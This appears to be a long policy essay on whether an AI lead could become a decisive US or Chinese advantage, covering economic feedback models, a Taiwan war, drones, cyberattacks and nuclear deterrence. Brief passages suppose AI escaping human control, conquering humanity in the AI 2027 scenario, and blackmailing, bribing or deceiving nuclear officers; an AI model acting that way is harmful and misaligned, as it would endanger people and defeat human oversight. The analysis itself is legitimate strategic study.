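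Influence over information depends on whose AI systems people use, and they do not always choose the most capable model. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how China's open models reinforce its industrial dominance. Open models spread easily because anyone can download and alter them, but their makers give up much of the control they would need to exert power through them. New weapons would also take time to field.

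The remaining mechanisms could make the leader weaker. The first country to build AGI is also the most likely to suffer the first serious loss of control over it. It may also face mass unemployment and political conflict before its rival does, and CNAS recommends programmes to cushion American society against this. CNAS also advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China builds it first, advice that makes sense only if the United States could survive being second for at least a while.

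### When a lead feeds on itself

Sytsma's report concerns the economic version of a decisive advantage, in which a lead keeps growing until the follower can no longer catch up by any policy open to it. His model has a leader and a follower who differ in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their hardware. In slightly simplified notation, the quality gap changes each year as follows:

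change in quality gap = φ + λ × (quality gap) + β × (deployment gap)

Here φ is a temporary head start. λ is negative if imitation shrinks the gap, and positive if better AI speeds up AI research. β measures how much a country learns from using AI. In a companion equation for deployment, ρ measures how strongly better AI leads to wider use.

When λ is positive, the gap can explode by itself. A lead can also compound when λ is negative, through what Sytsma calls a flywheel, in which use improves the AI and better AI attracts more use. If hardware is plentiful, the lead compounds this way whenever β × ρ exceeds the product of the rates at which the quality gap and the deployment gap fade. If both gaps fade at 0.2 a year, the threshold is only 0.04.

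Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The gap between leader and follower kept widening in about 80 per cent of them. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader became 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years, depending on the head start and how quickly capital moved.

These shares are not probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts. He had no historical precedent to draw on, so he sampled β and ρ uniformly between 0 and 1. The product of two such numbers is above 0.04 about 83 per cent of the time, so the frequency of runaway leads depends heavily on the ranges he chose. He also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it.

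Lengthening the head start from three months to 24 affected how far the gap widened, but hardly changed whether it widened at all. This follows from the structure of the model, in which the feedbacks determine the direction. It is still a good reason not to focus on the number of months between two laboratories. Eight months could be trivial or ruinous, depending on how much a country's AI contributes to its next AI and to its economy in the meantime.

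### The case that adoption takes years

Several scholars think these feedbacks will be weak because people and institutions change slowly. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that states have risen more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies than by inventing them. In his account, the United States overtook Britain partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether a military can adopt an innovation depends on its cost and on how much the organisation must change to use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread only as fast as people and organisations can adapt, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

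According to figures Sytsma collected for his model, smartphones took four years to go from 10 to 50 per cent of users, a chip factory takes between two and a half and six and a half years to build, and a data centre takes between 15 months and five and a half years. An eight-month lead in models is short compared with these delays. If a follower started eight months late but needed only three years to absorb a new kind of AI, it would finish four months before a leader that needed four years.

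China could be that follower. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for manufacturing, health care, research and government, and are not aiming at AGI. A national programme called AI Plus promotes its use. The Next Web reports that China also installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. But that doesn't prove China's AI is advanced. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns that Americans often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities.

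### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Those who expect a fast transition reply that past technologies spread slowly because people had to learn to use them. They argue that an AI agent able to read manuals, rewrite old software and train staff would do much of the reorganising itself. Aschenbrenner extends the argument to physical work with his scenario of robot factories.

Diffusion theory also explains less about projects that only a few hundred people need to adopt, because Ding's argument concerns productivity across an economy. Only one agency needs to adopt a cyber weapon, and a government could exempt a few urgent programmes from its normal procedures. The more a decisive advantage depends on hacking or a single new device, the less slow adoption elsewhere should reassure a rival.

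The most telling evidence from 2026 comes from AI companies. METR found a speed-up at Anthropic, which suggests that an organisation can absorb AI quickly. But Anthropic is close to the ideal case, because its staff write software for a living and want the tools to work. Even there, progress rose far less than staff thought their own productivity had.

Ordinary offices seem to be benefiting from AI more slowly. In late 2025, Negele and colleagues found tentative signs of productivity gains in some surveys of AI agents in white-collar work and a negligible effect in others. Disorganised company data was one of the main obstacles. Bloomberg Intelligence expects China's AI industry to remain unprofitable until perhaps 2030 because of a price war in a market with more than 1,100 language models. Low prices make AI cheap for Chinese firms to adopt but leave developers less to spend on the next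 generation of models.

On present evidence, AI speeds up adoption in software and AI research, but nobody has yet shown that it does so in factories or armed forces. This pattern would favour a leader whose route to dominance depended on software.

### Does everyone else stand still?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a different objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that in the scenario, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's economy and defences stay roughly where they are. But the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he says a world capable of that could protect itself far better than ours can.

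His main example is the engineered plague that kills humanity in the race ending. Better ventilation and ultraviolet light might cut transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of about 18. He expects defenders to win in computer security in the long run, because developers with good AI could find the flaws in their programs before releasing them. People could consult a slightly weaker AI that was loyal to them for protection against one with superhuman powers of persuasion. He thinks an imperfect defence can still deter an attack if it gives the attack a high chance of partly failing.

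Buterin is right that many accounts of decisive advantage compare future attacks with present defences. But in *AI 2027*, this objection applies more to the AI's conquest of humanity than to the American-Chinese rivalry, because China keeps improving and both sides arm. His argument also depends on the size of the gap. He writes that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up at all. If the ratio is 1.6 to 1, a defender's AI should find most of the flaws that an attacker's AI would find, but there is little reason to expect this at 256 to 1.

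If institutions change slowly, they will also be slow to install Buterin's defences. A defender has to repair every flaw and fit filters and sensors in a great many buildings, while an attacker may need only one flaw in one system.

### Signs that a lead had become decisive

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody she spoke to had a clear answer. Several observations together would come closer to answering the question than any number of months could.

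One sign that a lead could last would be a lag that grew with each release while progress sped up. Epoch puts the lag since 2023 at four to 14 months, with no such trend so far, although a hidden lead inside the laboratories could be growing. Another sign would be that copying no longer closed the gap, because a follower that obtained the leader's models, by theft or download, lacked the chips to match the leader's results.

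It should also show in the economy. Sytsma recommends watching how quickly countries deploy AI, how much they invest in hardware and how much their models improve through use. His hundredfold income gap after 20 years would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. Even a quarter of that difference would soon show in figures for electricity, construction and trade.

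A decisive military advantage is harder to prove. The leader would have to be able to defeat its rival's forces, including nuclear forces, after the rival had improved them with its own AI, and be confident enough of this to act. Tests against old equipment would not establish this. CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive as a discrete or observable event. Much the same is true of a decisive advantage, since a government might have one without daring to rely on it, or wrongly believe it had one.

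## The conventional military balance in the Taiwan Strait

A war over Taiwan is the most likely setting in which the United States or China would use a lead in AI against the other's forces. To take the island, China would have to carry an army across at least 130 kilometres of open water and keep it supplied under fire. The best public evidence on how an invasion might go without advanced AI comes from two sets of wargames by CSIS. Unlike the AGI exercises, these games produce estimates of losses.

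### The invasion and blockade games

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a wargame of a Chinese amphibious invasion of Taiwan that was run 24 times. The assumptions ranged from optimistic to pessimistic, and one case had Taiwan fighting alone. In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, and Taiwan kept its autonomy. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the winning side suffered tens of thousands of casualties and lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships, and that long-range precision missiles soon ran out.

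One of the wargame's designers told FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, that the United States lost 400 or 500 aircraft in the base case. The US Air Force has just over 1,900 combat aircraft. In most runs, China also put both American aircraft carriers in the region out of action. Typically, about 10,000 Chinese troops were killed, and China lost about 155 combat aircraft and 138 major ships.

The share of runs that China lost depends on which assumptions the designers chose to vary, so it is not the probability that China would lose. The Pentagon keeps the results of its own games secret, but analysts and game organisers cited by The Washington Times (2023) have said that China often wins them.

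A blockade would require less of China's army than an invasion. For CSIS's *Lights Out?*, the same designers ran 26 war games of a blockade set in 2028. In five games the players chose how far to escalate. In the rest the designers fixed each side's level of violence, from Chinese coastguards boarding merchant ships to strikes on the Chinese mainland and on American bases in Japan. For each week of the war, a model calculated which merchant ships were available, how much cargo reached Taiwan and how much electricity the island could generate. The players then decided what to do the next week.

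CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) describes war games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. If no ships got through, Taiwan ran out of coal in the ninth week and its electricity production fell to 20 per cent of normal, enough only for emergency services. In a game where American and Taiwanese forces escorted convoys to the island, electricity fell to 35 per cent of its peacetime level and then recovered fully within 20 weeks. The American and Taiwanese side lost more than a hundred merchant ships, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and China's military losses were comparable. In some of the free-play games the players escalated to a high level of violence, while in others they found a way to stop. The games' designers concluded that a blockade would be damaging and risky for Beijing, and that Taiwan could not withstand China without American help.

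### What has changed since 2023

China now appears to spend more on military equipment than the United States. A Washington consultancy estimates that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) spent $158 billion in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon (CBS News, *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, 2026). A Pentagon report of December 2025 confirmed that China has fielded the DF-27, a conventionally armed missile with a range of up to 8,000 kilometres (summarised in ANI, *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report*, 2026). One version can attack ships, so American vessels are at risk almost anywhere in the Pacific. New landing barges may also let the PLA use beaches that analysts had thought unsuitable for an invasion.

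More equipment does not guarantee that the PLA can use it well. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), which draws partly on interviews with military personnel from the United States, Taiwan and four other countries that deal with the PLA, finds that the force has improved in almost every area but still has serious weaknesses. Commanders share authority with political commissars, which could slow decisions in combat, and purges have removed many senior officers. The PLA is poor at hunting submarines and could struggle to strike targets it had not planned for. Corruption may have left it with defective weapons and falsified training records.

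American intelligence agencies seem to share this mixed view. *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan* (Yang, 2026) reports their judgement that the PLA is making "steady but uneven progress" and that Beijing knows an amphibious assault would carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened.

The largest change on the American side is the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. By late April the United States had fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles and between 1,500 and 2,000 air-defence missiles, according to officials quoted in Hindustan Times' *Iran War Complicates Contingency Plans to Defend Taiwan, Some U.S. Officials Say*. CSIS estimates, as reported by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, that the United States has used about 27 per cent of its Tomahawks, more than two-thirds of its Patriot interceptors and over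 80 per cent of its interceptors for THAAD, another missile-defence system. Becca Wasser, a wargame designer at Bloomberg, says in ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* that in every game she has run, a conflict in the Pacific very quickly becomes "a war of missiles".

Officials disagree about how much the munitions shortages matter, and some doubt that the United States could fully carry out its plans for defending Taiwan in the near term. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate that he saw no real harm to deterrence for now. Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won't undercut deterrence of China* (2026) also considers it highly unlikely that the shortages would cause deterrence to fail. In *Munition Inventories*, Park (2026) found in November that some stocks were in good shape and a few were critically short. Deterrence may well hold, since Beijing has many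 other reasons for caution. But if it failed, the United States would start the war with fewer interceptors to protect the bases and ships that already suffered heavily in the CSIS games.

Taiwan is spending more on drones. Its legislature passed a six-year budget of NT$240 billion ($7.3 billion) for unmanned systems, according to *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026* (Ha, 2026). In September the cabinet proposed extra money to speed up domestic defence projects.

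### Finding and hitting ships, aircraft and bases

Political scientist James Fearon expects AI-improved targeting to favour the defender in most conventional wars. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that attackers have to cross open ground to take territory, which exposes them to fire. Attackers also use surveillance to direct the fire that keeps defenders pinned down, but he sees no reason why AI should improve that fire more than the defenders' fire at advancing units. He adds that AI might give defenders much more sophisticated mines.

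This argument applies unusually well to an invasion of Taiwan. Landing ships are large, slow and visible against the sea, and they must land at one of a limited number of beaches. Missiles that could distinguish loaded transports from decoys and empty ferries would let the defenders waste fewer of their scarce shots.

A blockade reverses the roles, because convoys bound for Taiwan would have to cross open water exposed to Chinese missiles, aircraft and submarines. If China could find and hit ships more reliably, Taiwan's electricity supply might not recover as it did in the CSIS game. Better targeting could therefore make an invasion harder and a blockade more effective, which could lead Beijing to choose a blockade.

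American forces would also be exposed in an invasion, because many of their reinforcements have to cross the Pacific. Fearon acknowledges that China could use better targeting to disable American forces in the first stage of an attack. He notes that American bases and ships in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, even without AGI. He proposes relying more on submarines, mobile launchers and bombers that keep moving, but concedes that the defender would need time to make this change.

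AI would add little to China's ability to strike airfields, whose positions it has known for decades, but could add much more against truck-mounted launchers that fire and drive away. Jones and colleagues expect the PLA to struggle with unplanned targets like these, so software that sorted satellite and radar data within minutes might repair one of its main weaknesses. UNIAN reports that China has deployed survey ships and underwater sensors on a large scale to map the oceans. If AI could also pick submarines out of that data, the defenders would lose some of their safest means of sinking an invasion fleet. For now this remains a possibility, and Jones and colleagues still call undersea warfare the Chinese navy's "Achilles' heel".

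The side trying to hide its forces can also use AI. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021) describes machine learning as excellent at finding objects in a cluttered background but easy to fool. A cheap decoy is worth using if it draws a missile that takes years to replace. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) suggests that AI might be more useful for misdirection than for the all-seeing surveillance that American planners had long wanted. Both works predate current models, which are harder to fool in some ways, but the contest between hiding and finding continues.

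### Large numbers of drones

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026) divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It favours quantity over quality. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes RAND's example, in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller number of better ones.

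The example rests on a mathematical model from the First World War. In its best-known form, the square law of the engineer Frederick Lanchester, a force's fighting strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units:

strength = quality × number²

By this rule, 950 drones are an even match for 475 that are each four times as good. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. The rule assumes that every drone can reach every opponent. Over the strait, small drones would have to fly far and might arrive in separate groups, which would reduce the advantage of numbers.

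AI matters here because each pilot can fly only a limited number of drones. Scharre visited Ukraine and reports in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most drones there were flown remotely by human pilots, so they depended entirely on a communications link. Jamming that link is an obvious defence. A drone that could recognise a landing ship and steer itself for the last few kilometres would not need the link over that distance, and one person could launch hundreds.

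Drones have helped both attackers and defenders in recent wars. Fearon credits them with helping Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region in the Caucasus, and Ukraine to hold back Russia. Ukraine also smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. China might try a similar attack on aircraft parked in Japan, though surprise would matter more than advanced AI in such an attack.

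China would have a great production advantage in a long war. Taiwan's new budget provides about $1.2 billion a year for unmanned systems, less than 1 per cent of what China spent on all its military equipment in 2024. But Taiwan would need to destroy only enough transports to stop the PLA from landing and supplying an army, not win a battle between swarms, and a transport costs far more than a drone and takes far longer to build. On balance, large numbers of autonomous drones would probably help Taiwan against an invasion if it bought them beforehand and stored them where Chinese missiles could not destroy them on the first day.

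### Attacks on command networks

Modern forces need networks to pass on orders, share target positions and track supplies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found that models are quickly getting better at carrying out cyberattacks without human help. But success against a test network does not show that a model could shut down a well-defended military network.

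Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that no cyberattack has ever disabled an opponent's society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use its full arsenal. He considers cyberwar the field where AGI is most likely to outdo people, but he sees no reliable way for it to reach a system isolated from outside networks. Isolation protects a missile's launch controls better than it protects a fleet at sea, which has to communicate.

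Fearon thinks strong cyber capabilities on both sides might be a mild force for peace. A commander could not be sure whether the enemy was already inside his systems. If a radar failed in an exercise, he might not know whether the cause was sabotage or an ordinary fault. This doubt would lower his confidence in any complicated operation, in attack or defence.

In the strait, doubt about the reliability of military networks would probably affect China more, because an invasion requires thousands of vehicles, ships and aircraft to arrive in the right order. A Taiwanese missile crew with orders to fire at approaching ships needs much less coordination. But a defence that relied on American forces spread from Japan to Hawaii would also depend on its networks.

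The exception would be an AI lead that let one side find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling the other's command and surveillance networks. Fearon says this could greatly strengthen conventional operations, at least in the short run, but he does not know whether it is realistic or whether the victim would notice in advance. The United States could use such a lead to cut off a Chinese fleet in the strait from its orders. Jones and colleagues already recommend attacks on PLA networks to set commanders and commissars against each other. China could use the lead to delay the American response during the crossing, when the invasion would be most vulnerable.

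A network failure would also have to last beyond the initial landing to be decisive. A few days of confusion might allow China to land its first troops, but they would need supplies for weeks afterwards. The strongest case for a decisive cyberattack therefore depends on whether AI could keep breaking into networks as fast as the defenders restored them.

### Better plans and exploitable blind spots

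An AI system could help China compare thousands of landing plans, accounting for tides, port capacity and expected losses. It could help Taiwan schedule convoys and decide which power stations should get the remaining fuel. China probably has more to gain because its operation is more complicated to organise, but only if it knows the condition of its own forces. If PLA units have falsified their maintenance records, as Jones and colleagues suspect, a planning system that relied on them would assign missions to ships that could not sail.

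Even a perfect planner would face an enemy who tried to be unpredictable. Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses between lines of attack by flipping a coin in private. No amount of intelligence would reveal the choice before the order went out. Weisiger makes a related point about the German conquest of France in 1940, which succeeded partly because the Allies misjudged where the main attack would come. If they had understood sooner, they could have cut off the German army. An AGI might have identified the German plan as the best one available, but the plan could still have failed.

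Weisiger also argues that a military AGI would have blind spots, especially when first deployed. Current AI solves hard problems but also makes basic errors that few people would make, and an enemy would look for them. The danger could be worse for a large drone force running a single model, because a trick that fooled one drone would probably fool them all. Developers can search for such flaws beforehand by having AI systems attack one another in simulations. But no two advanced navies have fought a war with modern missiles, so developers would have little real data to check the simulations against.

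How much a defender benefits from blind spots in an attacker's AI depends on how long the war lasts. Ukraine and Russia have had years to answer each other's drones with jammers and nets, but Taiwan might have only days to discover, for example, that Chinese targeting software ignored trucks covered in a particular pattern. Possible blind spots are still a good reason for an attacker to doubt its own AI, even if a defender can't count on finding them in time.

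### From an idea to a fielded force

AI could also design better weapons and help factories make more of them. Fearon thinks the most important military effect of AGI may be to influence which country can make its defence industry radically more efficient. He adds that the country would have to settle conflicts over money and jobs, and that its ability to do so depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

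Before a new design can affect a war, engineers have to test it, and companies have to build production lines and find suppliers. Troops then have to learn to use it, and commanders have to work out how it fits with everything else. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats new technology as only one of four components of a military revolution, along with new military systems, new ways of operating and changes in organisation.

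Recent experience gives some idea of the delays, even for existing weapons. The missile figures below come from a CSIS analysis reported in Ynetnews' *US will need years to rebuild weapons stockpiles after Iran war* (2026).

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Replace the JASSM air-launched cruise missiles used against Iran | Several months to a year |
| Restore stocks of SM-3 and SM-6 naval missiles | Two years |
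| Replace the Tomahawks and the Patriot and THAAD interceptors | At least three years |
| Carry out Taiwan's budget for unmanned systems | Six years |
| Teach the PLA's services to fight jointly | More than a decade, still unfinished |

CSIS found that the main obstacle to rebuilding American stocks was time rather than money. Some officials believe heavy investment and cheaper designs could shorten the wait. They may be right about simple drones and missiles, which need fewer specialised parts, but warships and submarines would still take years to build.

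AI could shorten some stages of fielding a new weapon much more than others. Suppose a new missile takes three years to design and test, three to put into production and one to introduce to the troops. If AI made design and testing 25 times as fast, the speed-up *AI 2027* gives for American AI research in August 2027, that stage would take about six weeks. The whole process would still take more than four years. To bring it under a year, AI would also have to transform factories and training, as Aschenbrenner expects it to do with robots.

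Short-timeline scenarios allow far less time than this. In *AI 2027*, nine months pass between China's theft of OpenBrain's model in February 2027 and the Chinese leader's offer of concessions in November. Ynetnews reports that the United States received 207 Tomahawks in 2026. At that rate, it would receive about 155 more in nine months, less than a sixth of the number it fired at Iran in under two months. A lead of one to three years, as in Aschenbrenner's scenario, would leave time to build many simple drones but hardly any new ships.

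The faster AI progresses, the more a war during the transition would depend on weapons that already existed when it began. This makes the American missile shortage important, because CSIS expects it to last several years, and on the shortest timelines AGI would arrive within that period.

### Changes that need only software

Some improvements could avoid most of these delays. An AI system that finds flaws in computer networks needs no factory, and its owner can also use it to repair their own networks. Better software could combine data from satellites and radars already in place. It could also improve the routes of ships and aircraft, or enable existing drones and missiles to recognise targets and ignore decoys, if they carry processors powerful enough to run it.

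Armed forces would still have to test such software and persuade commanders to trust it. Testing could take months in peacetime, though a government that expected war might accept more risk. Even so, an eight-month lead in AI could affect the military balance in the strait.

Better software would most help the side with the most weapons within range of the battle. If it raised the chance that a missile hits a ship from one in four to one in two, each hit would take two missiles on average instead of four. The United States could get more hits from its reduced stocks, but China would have more missiles to improve. American intelligence puts China's missile force at 3,450, according to UNIAN. China could therefore gain more from adequate software, even if the United States got better software first.

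A lead of this sort might not last long. An enemy could change its decoys once it noticed they had stopped working, and could fix a flaw in its network once it found it. A government that wanted to exploit such a lead by invading would need ships, troops and supplies in position beforehand, and those preparations would be hard to hide.

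## Nuclear deterrence against a rival with superior AI

Any war over Taiwan between China and the United States would be fought under the threat of nuclear weapons. Each side can destroy the other's cities today, and could still do so after losing a fleet or an air force. Whether a lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage therefore depends largely on whether AI could take that ability away from the other side.

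### Why a surviving arsenal limits what a rival can demand

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's population. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped nuclear strategy in the 1960s, thought the weapons were revolutionary because they removed that step. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon applies this to AI, arguing that a state with a second-strike capability can punish an invader even after losing on the battlefield, so a rival's better drones or bigger factories do not make that state safe to conquer.

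Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country take over a nuclear-armed rival. His example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it cannot safely invade and has failed to coerce the Kim regime into stopping its weapons programme.

Nuclear states can still fight and threaten each other. Fearon compares a conventional war between major powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger and more skilful side wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose each week of a confrontation adds about 2 percentage points to that risk. A government willing to accept a total risk of 4 per cent would back down after two weeks against an opponent willing to accept 10 per cent, even if the first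 government had the better army. How much each side cares about the outcome therefore matters at least as much as its strength. Fearon names Taiwan among the issues over which states might run such risks.

By this logic, nuclear weapons protect a state's survival better than its lesser interests. Fearon accepts that a state with superior AI might seize marginal territory from a nuclear opponent that did not care enough about it to raise the risk of nuclear war.

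### How AI might disarm a nuclear power

Aschenbrenner expects sensors, drones and interceptors to overcome a rival's nuclear forces. He thinks a state with a couple of years' lead in superintelligence could probably overcome them without taking significant casualties. He imagines thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, and even a way to deactivate all the rival's nuclear weapons remotely.

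*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, discusses similar dangers more tentatively. It suggests that AI might create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide, locate every mobile launcher, or enable a missile defence that stopped all retaliation. AI might also interfere with command by generating elaborate deceptions that left a rival's leaders unsure what was happening.

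One analysis distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals at that state's mercy. It classifies a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure as subnuclear. A rival whose power grid and ports were successfully attacked would still have its missiles.

### The search for submarines and mobile launchers

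The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how advanced AI might detect submarines by picking out their faint wakes and the slight changes they cause in water temperature. To find missiles on land, it might combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals with information on the routines of missile crews.

Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that combining all this battlefield data could be beyond any computer. Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains Geist's two reasons. First, some of the data will be false, because sensors fail and enemies plant disinformation, and nobody can tell from the data alone which parts to ignore. Second, each additional sensor rules out some mistaken pictures of the battlefield but makes the right one harder to compute, and the computing power needed can grow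 faster than anyone can supply it.

If three sensors each report 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match their reports. A good program would not check them all, but for some problems of this kind nobody knows a method that is both quick and always right.

Lin admires the book but points out two limits to the argument. The result applies to the worst possible battlefield, and most real ones might be easier. A computer can also often find an approximate answer with far less work. Both limits seriously qualify any claim that a disarming strike is mathematically impossible.

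However, an approximate answer is less useful for disarming a rival than for most military tasks. A system that found 98 of 100 launchers would be very effective in a conventional war, but the two it missed could destroy cities. The side hiding its launchers can also build decoys and move the real ones at random, so that no pattern gives them away. The Modern War Institute suggests underwater drones that imitate the signature of a missile submarine. Geist expects AI to help most with countermeasures, because a state knows its own forces better than an attacker does and can test its countermeasures against them.

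An attacker might avoid part of the search by following submarines from port. Chinese analysts have discussed using large groups of underwater drones to track American missile submarines through narrow passages. That would be much easier than searching an ocean, although the submarines' own navy would be nearby and could hunt the drones.

Deterrence also depends on how quickly submarine detection improves. *AI and International Security*, by OpenAI's Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), considers a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast by 2030. The following decade would then bring a century's worth of progress before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, but it shows a weakness in the argument that states will always adapt. They can change patrol routes or build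 decoys quickly, but they cannot replace a submarine fleet in a few years.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose an attacker must destroy n launchers and has the same chance, p, of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is pⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each target | 14 targets | 100 targets | 400 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 87% | 37% | 2% |
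| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 67% |
| 0.9995 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An attack with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. To be 95 per cent confident of destroying them all, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each launcher, or one failure in roughly 2,000 attempts. Few military operations are that reliable, and this one would require every sensor, missile and crew to perform almost perfectly on the same day.

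The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that each launcher survives or fails independently. If all 100 launchers received their orders through the same model of radio, and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of disabling that model, each launcher would be in the same danger as before, but the chance that the attacker disables all of them would rise from 37 to 99 per cent. In the other 1 per cent of cases, all 100 would remain able to fire. Adding more launchers with the same radio would not reduce the attacker's chance of disabling them all.

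A superior AI would be most dangerous to a nuclear deterrent if it could find a single flaw that disabled the whole arsenal, and models are already good at searching software for weaknesses. The best protection is for a state to keep submarines, silos and bombers with different electronics and different ways of receiving orders, so that an attacker would have to find several flaws at once.

The attacker would also have trouble knowing its odds. A disarming strike happens only once and cannot be rehearsed against the real enemy, and Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success. Simulations might produce a figure of 99.95 per cent, but that figure would depend on untested assumptions about Chinese radios or American submarine patrols. The further an AI's reasoning went beyond human understanding, the less a president could check it before relying on it and risking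 several cities.

### Missile defence and other ways to deliver a bomb

To show what superior defences can do, Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders intercepted 99 per cent of about 300 missiles. That is an excellent result against conventional warheads, but the same interception rate against nuclear warheads would still allow about three nuclear explosions.

Fearon considers a near-perfect defence even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partly in orbit can change course unpredictably, and decoys multiply the number of objects a defence must track. The defender also could not test the whole system at full scale. If an attacker feared that the enemy might take control of its missiles in flight, it could program them beforehand and cut off all later contact, though Fearon calls this dangerous.

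A state that could no longer trust its missiles might also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities or release nuclear-armed underwater drones from merchant ships near ports. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, apparently in part because of concern about American missile defences. Fearon wonders why governments that cannot stop drug smuggling would be sure they could stop such attacks. AI might greatly improve border searches, but the defender would again need to be nearly certain of stopping an enemy with many options.

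Fearon treats a disarming strike and a near-perfect defence as alternatives, which makes nuclear deterrence look harder to overcome than it might be. An attacker could combine the two, and neither would then have to be close to perfect. If a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of 600 warheads, 30 would remain, and a defence that stopped 90 per cent of those would let three through. The prospect of three nuclear explosions would still deter almost any government from attacking over a limited aim, but it might not deter a leader who thought national survival was at stake.

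### Attacks on nuclear command

If a cyberattack prevented leaders from sending launch orders, an attacker would not have to find every missile. Fearon's main answer is that the disruption would probably be temporary. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored communications. The effects of sabotaging the weapons themselves could last longer.

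States already isolate many of their nuclear systems from outside networks, and Fearon expects them to do so more strictly if the threat grows. Some links must still use radio, but he thinks strong encryption and printed tables of random codes could together protect them. The Modern War Institute counts more than 250 systems in the American command network, on the ground, in the air, at sea and in space. Having so many systems gives an intruder many places to try to get in, but it may also give the United States other channels when one fails.

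People are harder to isolate from an AI than machines are. Fearon admits he has no good answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control the weapons, though he suspects that nuclear war would then be far from the world's worst problem. Ordinary bribery and deception are less far-fetched, and an AI could try them on many officers at once. But the attacker would still need enough officers to comply at the same time, and none to report the approach.

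### Chinese and American forces

China's arsenal is growing but remains much smaller than America's. *China's Nuclear Arsenal Growth* (Miller, 2026) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that China had about 620 warheads at the beginning of 2026. About 34 of these were deployed with operational forces, up from 24 a year earlier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* (2025) found that the vast majority of China's warheads were in storage.

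*United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads. An earlier edition counted 1,770 deployed warheads: about 970 on submarine-launched missiles, 400 on land-based missiles, 300 at bomber bases and 100 in Europe.

China's deterrent is more vulnerable than America's. An attacker that found China's storage sites could destroy many warheads before crews had fitted them to missiles, leaving fewer for a missile defence to stop. A strike and defence that would let through three of China's 600 warheads would let through about nine of America's 1,770 deployed warheads. The United States, which faces the weaker deterrent, also leads in AI.

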